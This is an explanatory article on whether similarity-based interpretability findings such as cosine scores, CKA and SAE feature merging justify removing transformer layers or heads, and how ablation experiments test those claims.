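# Can correlational interpretability findings justify removing model components, and how does ablation test it?

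## What does it mean for a model component to be redundant?

A component of a neural network is redundant when the network can do without it because something else in the network supplies, or can supply, the same contribution. A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can remove or overwrite: a single neuron, an attention head, an MLP, a whole layer, or one direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. Large models are expensive to run and hard to understand, so it is useful to find parts they don't need. Researchers often find parts that look unnecessary, such as a layer whose vectors are nearly the same as its neighbour's or a head whose output is close to zero, and it is easy to conclude that these parts can be removed. How sound that conclusion is depends on what "redundant" means, and the literature uses the word for several different things.

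### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. The MLP is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately.

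What matters for removal is how a layer hands on its result. It adds to the vector it received and does not replace it. If h is the vector that enters a layer and g(h) is what the layer computes from it, the output is

f(h) = h + g(h).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The outputs of the heads within a layer also add together, so an experimenter can subtract one head's contribution as cleanly as a whole layer's.

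Removing a layer means setting g to zero, which leaves f(h) = h, so the stream still runs from input to output. In an older design, where each layer's output replaces its input, the same deletion would cut the only path. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared the two designs on image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, a plain chain, dropped its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. They explain this by counting paths. Multiplying out the sums in a residual network of n blocks gives 2ⁿ paths from input to output, each going through or around every block, and deleting one block leaves half of them. Language models are similarly tolerant.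 Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped adjacent layers, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training.

A working path is not yet a working model, though. After the deletion, later layers receive h where they used to receive h + g(h), and they may compute something quite different from it. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate this effect. When layer i runs before layer j, the part of j's contribution that exists only because i ran first is

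δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

The damage from deleting layer i therefore comes from gᵢ(h) and δ together, and it varies greatly between layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, removing layers 27 to 29 raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 19.3 to 34.7. Removing layers 1 to 3 raised it to about 4,859, even though the stream was intact in both cases.

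The additive design also makes layers look more similar than their contributions are, because each state is the previous state plus what the layer adds. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, analysed an idealised case in which each layer's addition is unrelated to the others. Even then, their index of how many distinct states the stream passes through stays below two, however many layers the network has.

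Neurons, heads and layers are parts of a model's architecture, but its computation need not divide into the same parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore also study features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. They usually model a feature as a direction in the space of internal vectors. A feature can be spread over many neurons, each of which can contribute to many other features. Deleting a neuron may therefore partly remove several features at once, so claiming that a neuron is redundant is different from claiming that a feature is.

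### Observing a model and changing it

A researcher can record a model while it runs normally, or change it and see what happens. Recordings give correlational evidence, such as which vectors resemble each other, which heads put weight on which tokens, and which activity accompanies which output. Changing the model gives causal evidence because the researcher alters one thing and holds the rest of the set-up fixed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field learned to distinguish the two. Early work treated attention weights, which measure how strongly a head draws on each token, as a guide to what a model uses. Serrano and Smith then found that removing high-attention tokens often changed the predictions little, while removing low-attention ones sometimes caused outright failure.

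The standard causal test for a component is ablation. In its simplest form, the experimenter sets the component's output to zero, reruns the same inputs and measures what changed. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues introduced this test for attention heads in 2019 and applied it to the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one; most contributed little. Zero is only one possible replacement value, and not always the fairest. If the loss stays within a stated margin on stated tasks, the component is dispensable, but the test doesn't show why removing it had little effect.

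### Three definitions that come apart

Researchers who write about redundancy often mean a quantity other than the ablation result. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study of when vision–language models (which process image and text tokens together) can skip layers, defines the alternatives formally. Here X is the state before a layer and Y is the state after it, both random because the input is random. Z is what the task requires, such as the right answer, and ε is a small tolerance.

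A layer is geometrically redundant if its output Y is, on average, close to its input X, or formally, if E[ρ(X, Y)] < ε for some distance ρ. This is typically cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a layer that is redundant by this measure barely changes the vector's direction on average.

Informational redundancy is H(Y | X) < ε. H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known.

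Functional redundancy means that the best possible estimate of Z from the later state Y is close, on average, to the best possible estimate from the earlier state X: E[‖E[Z | Y] − E[Z | X]‖²] < ε.

Geometric redundancy is the easiest kind to measure, since it needs no labels and no intervention. Hartman and colleagues warn that a small change in representation does not guarantee a small change in performance, but they prove that geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy if there is a limit on how fast the best estimate of Z changes as the state moves. The resulting bound grows with the square of that rate, so it guarantees little when the rate is large. They also concede that informational redundancy is "not very meaningful" for layers. A layer's output is a deterministic function of its input, so once the input is known, no uncertainty about the output remains, whether or not the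 layer is useful.

Functional redundancy does not guarantee that a layer can be safely removed, though it sounds closest to what an engineer wants to know. It compares the best estimates that anyone could extract from the two states, but the rest of the model can't necessarily extract them, because training fitted it to states in one particular form. A layer that only re-encodes everything into that form is functionally redundant, yet deleting it can break the model.

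A toy model with two components shows how much definitions of redundancy can differ. The task is to report z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stream starts at (10, z, 0). Component A adds a tenth of the second number to the third. Component B then adds 99 times the third number to itself, which multiplies it by 100. The model's answer is the sign of the third number.

| Component | State before | State after | Cosine distance | Result of deleting it |
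|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, z, 0) | (10, z, 0.1z) | 0.00005 | third slot stays at 0, no answer |
| B | (10, z, 0.1z) | (10, z, 10z) | 0.28 | answer still correct |

A is geometrically redundant because it hardly moves the vector, but the model cannot work without it. B moves the vector a long way, so it is not geometrically redundant, but the model can work without it, at least on a task that requires only the sign. Both are informationally redundant, because each state determines the next. Both are also functionally redundant, because the second slot holds z throughout and an ideal estimator could always read it from there. A therefore satisfies all three definitions and is still indispensable. Kim and Lim's δ accounts for A's importance, because everything B adds depends on A having run first.

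A component can also be geometrically redundant without being functionally redundant. Suppose the stream contained z only as a 0.1z term next to the 10, and a component cancelled that term. The vector would turn by the same tiny angle, but the stream would no longer carry any information about z, which could be recovered exactly before.

Trained models show a milder version of the same gap. Hartman and colleagues inserted image tokens only at layer 4, then tested the models on general questions about pictures. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the average cosine distance between adjacent image-token states at that point was 0.025, and accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. In Qwen 2.5 VL, the distance was about 0.032, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.7%. The distance measures the change from one layer to the next, not the total change over all four. It also leaves out how image tokens affect text tokens through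 attention, which the framework covers with a separate condition. Still, anyone relying on the distance alone would have treated the two models alike.

Even tests that measure only the output can give different results. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes four tests that researchers conflate when they call two layers equivalent: copying one layer's weights into the other's place, exchanging the two layers, deleting one, and averaging their weights. On Qwen3-8B, removals chosen by the exchange test were several times safer than those chosen by the copying test. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) goes further and argues that which layers are removable depends on the objective and the data used to choose them, so redundancy is not a fixed property of a trained model.

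### Redundant or idle

If an ablation shows that a component is dispensable, the component may be redundant in the strict sense, meaning that another component makes the same contribution or could make it. Or it may be idle, contributing nothing to the behaviour under test. A single ablation shows no change in the behaviour in either case.

Idle attention heads are common. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it can draw on, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose vector is close to zero (often the first token in the text). In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 ways of identifying such heads in 14 models. They then zeroed the heads they had identified, reasoning that only zeroing could verify that the heads were idle.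 On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an idle head was the average size of its output relative to the other heads in its layer. Attention weights alone missed many idle heads.

Their procedure picked a new set of heads for every input, so the figure does not mean that an engineer could permanently delete the same 12%. They also cite earlier work on Llama 2, in which the source of the text, Wikipedia or GitHub, could determine whether zeroing a head changed the loss. A head that adds almost nothing in the intact model may still be a backup that takes over when another head is removed, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported for GPT-2 small.

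Redundancy in the strict sense is a relation between components, so it needs a different measurement. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) zero one attention head, rescale another head in the same layer to whatever strength best restores the output, and record the fraction of the damage this repairs. In a test on images, choosing the best partner for each input repaired 37% of the damage on average, compared with 20–26% for partners chosen at random or by conventional scores. Because the measure divides by the damage from the deletion, they compute it only where that damage exceeds a threshold. This excludes idle heads, but it also excludes heads whose loss the network already compensates for without rescaling, which are arguably the purest case of redundancy.

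Whether a head is redundant or idle affects the decision to delete it. If two heads are redundant with each other, either can be removed safely, but not both. As Kadem and Zheng point out, testing such heads one at a time makes both look unimportant. An idle head has no such partner, and it can be reset and retrained instead, an option that pruning rules out. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 31–44% of heads in the BLOOM family of language models put almost all their weight on the first token, and traced this to the way BLOOM encodes distance between tokens. Resetting and retraining those heads in a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379 out of 384. The benefit to the model is less clear. A version retrained on web text improved on held-out web text (perplexity fell from 32.4 to 29.3)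 but got worse on a set of varied prompts (perplexity rose from 21.5 to 29.6), so some of the gain may come from extra training on that kind of text.

### Who removes components, and why

Engineers usually remove components to make a deployed model run faster and use less memory. Dropping a layer saves the running time and memory that layer used. *TELL-TALE* (2025), which removes layers greedily for one task at a time, reports that accuracy on the task can hold steady or even rise. Engineers care little whether a removed layer was redundant or idle, as long as the model still works on everything its users will ask of it.

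Interpretability researchers also remove parts to get a model simple enough to explain. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that sort sequences. The experiment let the first MLP read the first attention layer's output, then subtracted that output from the residual stream. The paper compared the model's top prediction with the original at every sorted position, on 500 sequences per model, and concluded that the decision needed nothing further from the attention output. The MLP still depended on the attention layer, so only the layer's direct route to the final answer was redundant. When the goal is to explain a model, researchers want to know why removing a part had little effect.

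Other people want to delete a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues list editing a model's internal mechanisms among the field's goals, and Kadem and Zheng describe work that suppressed toxic outputs by intervening on selected heads. Redundancy makes this harder, because if two components can each produce the unwanted output, ablating one of them leaves the behaviour in place. A developer who then concludes that the ablated component had no part in the behaviour will look for the cause elsewhere.

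## What does feature merging in activation geometry show?

Researchers looking for removable parts often start by recording a model's activations, because this takes far less compute than ablating every component. The recordings show the model's activation geometry, which is the lengths, angles and clustering of its internal vectors while it runs normally. One common finding is feature merging, in which features that are distinct at one point in the model share a direction, or fire together, at a later point. For example, "car" and "automobile" might have separate directions before a layer and a single direction after it. Whether this means that the model no longer uses the distinction, and that the layer does little the model needs, depends on what produced the merge.

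### Scores for whole layers

The simplest measurement is the cosine distance that Hartman and colleagues use for geometric redundancy. For a layer with input h and output f(h), this cosine score is

s = 1 − (h · f(h)) / (‖h‖ ‖f(h)‖),

averaged over many tokens. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same comparison to choose layers for removal, on the reasoning that a layer whose output points the same way as its input performs nearly an identity mapping. The score depends only on direction, so a layer that doubled every vector would also score 0. And because it handles each vector separately, it can't show whether two features moved towards each other.

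Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, works on whole sets of vectors. The experimenter runs n inputs, puts the vectors from one layer into the rows of a matrix X and those from another layer into the rows of Y, and subtracts the mean from each column. Linear CKA is then

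CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA can also be written in a form that is easier to interpret. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs at one layer, and YYᵀ is the same table at the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each flattened into a vector, as *SOTAlign* (2026) sets out. A high value means that the two layers arrange the inputs similarly. Rotating all the vectors, or scaling them all by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives this as a reason to use it across models of different sizes. This is a drawback when deciding whether to remove a layer, because a layer that only rotated its input would have a CKA of 1 with that input, yet deleting it could ruin every later layer that depends on particular directions.

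CKA is also a single number and, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, does not identify which features two sets of vectors share. A single input can also dominate it. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of vectors. Moving one input's vector in one set reduced their CKA almost to zero, although the classes stayed as separable as before. How well such scores predict how much removing a layer would harm performance needs to be tested, but neither score can locate a merge between two particular features.

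### Following features from layer to layer

For that, researchers need a tool that divides each vector into features. The usual one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list of non-negative numbers z₁, …, zₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

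â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Training favours an accurate reconstruction from few active terms. Each activation zⱼ together with its direction dⱼ is called a latent. Researchers infer what a latent represents from the texts on which it is active, and hope that it corresponds to a feature the model uses. It may not, so a merge between latents does not necessarily mean that features have merged.

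Each layer usually has its own SAE, so following a feature across layers means matching latents between SAEs. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched them by when they fire. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens, and one of their measures was how often a latent in one layer fired when a latent in the previous layer had fired. They found a clear case of merging. One latent in layer 0 responded to organisations with "Life" in their name, and another to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either was active, a single layer-1 latent for the term "Life" was active at least 99.9% of the time, much like the output of an OR gate.

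Merging may be more common than these examples suggest. With a strict matching threshold of 0.95 correlation, more than half of the latents at each layer appeared or disappeared between neighbouring layers, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were still present in the next layer but its SAE had failed to reconstruct them. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

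They also tested whether the links were causal. For a sample of pairs, they set the earlier latent to zero, added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it couldn't distort the result, and measured the change in the later latent. The effect grew with the correlation, but they describe correlations as only weak indicators of the effect. The test can also miss causal links in merges of the "Life" kind, because zeroing one earlier latent leaves its sibling, which can keep the later latent active.

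Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched latents by direction, which requires no text. They took a latent from the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B and looked for the closest direction in three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature along. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both the earlier stream and a module's output suggest that the module processed an existing feature.

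The two groups disagree about how useful directions are. Balcells and colleagues tried matching by direction but dropped it after unpromising early results. Laptev and colleagues found that removing the closest predecessor switched off the later latent much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. The choice made little difference for predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs. The groups used different models and SAEs, so each result may hold for the ones it was tested on.

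The matching rule also determines whether a merge can appear. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs latents one to one, so it cannot show merges. A rule that lets several earlier latents share one later partner can reveal a merge, but it always returns a closest partner, so it can also suggest a merge where no match is good.

### Sharing a direction and firing together

The definition of merging covers two different facts, and one can hold without the other. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the similarity of two firing patterns as

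ρ = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²]),

which is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents that always fire in proportion. They prove that two latents can have identical directions and ρ = 0, or directions at right angles and ρ = 1, even if the SAE reconstructs every vector exactly.

The effect of removing a latent depends on both facts and on the rest of the model. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map J, the similarity between the effects of removing latents j and k is

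ρ × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

Two latents with the same direction that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of 0. Latents at right angles can have the same effect if J maps both directions to the same output. The formula is only a first approximation for real models, because they are not linear.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether SAE latents with similar directions have similar effects when removed from two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, paired their latents by direction, and removed each latent and its partner separately. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. In one check, Li left every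 direction in place and shuffled the parts of the SAE that decide when each latent fires. The partners still had a cosine of 1, but none of the pairs passed. Li compared SAEs trained on the same layer, not features across layers, but the result bears on any merge based on direction alone because it shows that latents that point the same way are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Three explanations for a merge

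A layer can merge two features completely and still be one the model needs. For example, a layer might receive (1, 0) when one feature is present and (0, 1) when the other is. It swaps the two coordinates and adds the result to its input, so both inputs become (1, 1). This raises the cosine between them from 0 to 1. If a later unit fires only when the coordinates sum to more than 1.5, removing the layer breaks the model, because the sum drops from 2 to 1 and the unit no longer fires.

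A researcher who looked only at the layer's output could get the same picture in two other ways.

| What produced the merge | Vectors entering the layer | Vectors leaving the layer | Later sum with the layer | Later sum without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| An earlier layer | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The SAE | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the SAE rebuilds both as (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

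In the middle row, an earlier layer merged the features and this layer doesn't change them. In the bottom row, the model never merged them. The SAE has a single latent, which points along the diagonal, so it can only return the same vector for both inputs. Removing the layer changes nothing in either case.

Even a merge that the layer does perform may not matter. If the unit's threshold were 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would fire with or without the layer, and the geometry would be exactly the same. Even at 1.5, the unit needs the layer only to make the sum larger, because summing the coordinates already treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike. The cosine between the two outputs does not measure their size.

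To find out whether a layer inherited a merge, we can measure on both sides of it. Laptev and colleagues did much the same for single latents by matching them. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that features passed along from the previous layer became more common from about layer 16, and that the MLPs produced fewer new features after layer 18. A merge that appears late in that model may therefore well have been inherited.

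Features can also be close together even if no layer merged them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions, because each could then help to reconstruct the other. Clusters of related words were distinct when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800, but they returned at 800 with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Language models also group related features, and Prieto and colleagues argue that this mechanism helps explain it. If so, some of the closeness that researchers find is an efficient way of storing features that occur together.

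### When the autoencoder does the merging

The SAE in the bottom row of the table was too small, and this happens in practice. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a latent in an SAE with about 4,000 latents that mixed several loosely related concepts. An SAE with about 131,000 latents had separate latents for these concepts, including one for the Transformers film and toy franchise. A researcher who used a large SAE for one layer and a small one for the next would find merges that result more from the SAEs than from the model.

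Size is one cause of merging, and sparsity training is another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could represent it with two active latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But training favours few active latents, so the SAE can add the S direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

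They reproduced this with four artificial features at right angles. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then changed one feature so that it fired only when a more common one did. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer feature learned the sum of the two features' directions. That sum has a cosine of 1/√2 (about 0.71) with the common feature's direction, although the original two directions have a cosine of 0. Someone looking only at the SAE would conclude that the features partly overlapped.

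The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much along the S direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, zeroing the "short" latent did far more damage than zeroing any other. After they removed the S direction from it, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the "short" latent had been carrying the first-letter information in place of the main one.

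Researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. If the SAE for one layer keeps "short" and "starts with S" apart and the SAE for the next layer absorbs one into the other, a comparison across layers will show a merge even if the model did nothing to the features between those layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to detect absorption with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. An input shows signs of absorption when the probe for a concept responds strongly, the SAE latent for that concept is off, and another active latent points along the probe's direction.

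### Massive activations

A few very large values can distort all of these measurements. Language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. Early MLPs write these values, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens.

The worked example shows how extreme activation values affect cosines. If both inputs get a third coordinate of 100, which the layer doesn't change and the later unit ignores, the cosine between them before the layer rises from 0 to 0.9999, so the features seem to have merged already. The layer's cosine score falls from 0.29 to 0.00005, as low as component A's in the earlier toy model, even though the layer is just as necessary as before. Subtracting the mean would remove a constant like this one, but it can't fully remove values that are extreme at some tokens and absent at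 others.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how such values affect SAEs in ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They recorded the residual stream at a middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, then trained several SAEs per model, identical except for the random seed. The SAEs used TopK, which allows at most 64 latents to be active at a time but doesn't limit how strongly they fire. They ranked the latents by importance by zeroing each one and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They counted a latent as reproducible if an SAE trained with another seed had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

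In many of the models, the most important latents were less reproducible than latents chosen at random, even though the models depend on them most. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Qwen and three of the Pythia models showed a similar pattern.

Delisle and Tan trace this to the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the activations vary most. Massive activations are so large that PC1 accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in these middle layers. An SAE can rebuild that component with one latent that points along PC1, or with several that point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. TopK training does not favor either solution, so each run arrives at a different set of latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106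 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run.

The tiles are a reason for caution about ablation as well as geometry. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that lay outside PC1, which caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Most of the damage apparently came from disrupting the cancellation between tiles. The ablation did intervene on the model, but the component it removed existed only in one SAE's decomposition of that model.

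PC1 also makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. SAEs are usually scored by the share of variance they explain. If PC1 accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁). For Qwen, this factor was about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1. Most features lie outside PC1, so a merge found there may rest on a poor reconstruction.

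The remedy is to take PC1 out of the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the reproducible share of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers who already have an SAE can instead exclude latents that are even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking, which raised the share to 77.5–96% without retraining. Training with a penalty on the size of the activations also solves most of the problem. In GPT-2, it raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%.

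The distortion varies both between models and within them. The two Gemma models had the least dominant PC1, at 78% and 70% of the variance, and 87% and 92% of their top latents were reproducible without correction. This offers some reassurance about the results of Laptev and Chanin, which come largely from Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. Features could therefore look merged through the middle of that model and separate at the end simply because a large shared component had gone.

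### From a merge to an experiment

Some of these problems are easy to check for. A researcher can measure before and after the component, repeat the analysis with an SAE trained from another seed, and remove PC1 before analysing the features. These checks can rule out that the component inherited the merge or that the SAE created it, but they can't show that anything later in the model relies on the merge. Even a method designed to link features across layers needs an intervention to show that. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained a variant of the SAE so that the latents at each layer predict those at the next. In eight language models, the links between adjacent layers were stronger than with comparable methods. But the training directly optimized those links, so Kaneko and colleagues treat their interventions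 and ablations as the main independent evidence.

A merging result can suggest which component may be producing the merge, and researchers can test this by ablating that component on inputs that contain only one of the two features. If the component produces the merge, ablating it should separate the features again, and if later layers depend on what it adds, the model's behaviour on those inputs should get worse. If the features stay merged after the ablation, the merge came from somewhere else. If they separate but the behaviour doesn't change, the component does merge them, but those inputs give no evidence that the model depends on the merge.

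## How well does representation similarity predict the cost of removing a layer?

To help choose which layers to delete, the cosine score and CKA only have to distinguish the layers a model can work well without from the rest. Engineers have used similarity this way since at least 2024, often with good results.

### Pruning by cosine similarity

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the cosine score to prune models, which means making a trained model smaller by removing parts of it. They ran a model on text from books, computed each layer's score, and deleted the lowest-scoring layers without any further training. When they removed 10 of Llama 2-13B's 40 layers this way, its MMLU score fell by less than three points, and its average over 13 English and Chinese benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5. Models pruned to about the same size with three other methods averaged 35 to 48.

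Deleting a single layer tended to raise perplexity more when that layer had a higher score. But the amount of damage depended a lot on the metric. Removing nine layers from a compressed version of Llama 2-7B left its MMLU score roughly unchanged, at about 43, but raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

Men and colleagues expected the deepest layers to be the easiest to remove, because of a feature of the architecture. In most current language models, each layer rescales the vector it reads to a standard size before computing anything from it. What a layer adds therefore doesn't grow with depth, but the residual stream does, since every layer adds to it. In an untrained network, the stream's length after L layers is roughly proportional to √L. If the next layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length √L, its cosine score is

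s = 1 − √(L / (L + 1)),

which is 0.29 for L = 1 and only 0.016 for L = 30. Trained models also have high similarity in their deep layers, and Men and colleagues take this as a sign that those layers contribute little. However, the calculation applies to random weights, before any layer has learned anything. Some of the similarity in deep layers therefore comes from the architecture and says nothing about what the layers learned.

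The last layer did not behave as expected. Deleting it from Llama 2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of the damage came from losing its MLP, since perplexity rose to 12.35 when only the MLP was deleted and to 7.65 when only the attention was deleted. One proposed explanation is that the final MLP works as part of the classifier that picks the next token.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers. For a run of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they took the stream at the last token before the run, x_ℓ, and after it, x_ℓ₊ₙ, and computed the angular distance

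d = (1/π) arccos( (x_ℓ · x_ℓ₊ₙ) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_ℓ₊ₙ‖) ),

averaged over many texts. This is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They deleted the run with the smallest distance and usually gave the model a short period of recovery training. Models in the Llama 2 family kept most of their MMLU accuracy until 45–55% of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

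One experiment compared choosing layers by similarity with a rule that ignores similarity and deletes the deepest layers except the last. Without recovery training, the depth rule did much worse on Llama 2-70B, so similarity provided information about the effect of removal that depth alone did not. With recovery training, the two methods did about equally well.

Gromov and colleagues also explain why similarity should predict the effect of removing layers. If a run of layers barely changes the residual stream, removing them gives the next layer almost the same input as before. Its output should then be almost the same too, and so on to the end of the model. This argument assumes that later layers don't amplify small differences.

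### Similarity against random removal

A model might tolerate the removal of almost any layers, so a small loss after pruning by similarity doesn't show that the similarity scores helped. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni compared similarity with random choice on three image models, ViT, SwinV2 and DINOv2. They removed whole layers, MLPs alone, or a mixture of MLPs and attention parts. In each comparison, they removed the parts with the lowest cosine scores from one copy of the model and the same number of parts at random from other copies, using three random draws. They then trained only a new final classifier on each of up to five image datasets.

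Choosing what to remove by similarity gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 37 of 46 comparisons, with an average advantage of 5.3 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from ViT and SwinV2, where similarity gave higher accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons and the average advantage was about 8 points. Random removal lowered those models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points, depending on what was removed, while removal by similarity lowered it by at most 5. On DINOv2, similarity gave higher accuracy in 14 of 22 comparisons, and the average advantage of 2.1 points was not statistically significant. Viespoli and Nanni attribute the difference to how much the scores vary within each model. In DINOv2, the cosine similarity between input and output was at least 0.93 at every layer, so the scores gave little basis for ranking the layers.

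This is the clearest evidence in favor of similarity, because the comparison holds the number of removed parts fixed, but it probably overstates the benefit of similarity a little. Four of the 50 possible comparisons are missing because a smaller removal guided by similarity had already reduced accuracy too much on those datasets. The comparison also leaves out a fourth model, DINOv3, because every pruned version of it was significantly worse than the original.

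An engineer who knows only that similarity beats random choice also cannot predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Viespoli and Nanni tested some of the pruned models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, before training new classifiers. Removing the four lowest-scoring layers of ViT cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 3.3%, while DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten of its 40 layers.

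### How an essential layer can have the lowest score

Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, and a layer changes them from (100, 0) to (100, 1). The cosine distance between the two states is about 0.00005, so the layer looks safe to remove. But a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, and the model answers "yes" if the result is above 500. The result is 1,000 with the first layer and 0 without it, so removing that layer changes the answer. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) call this a snowball effect in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*.

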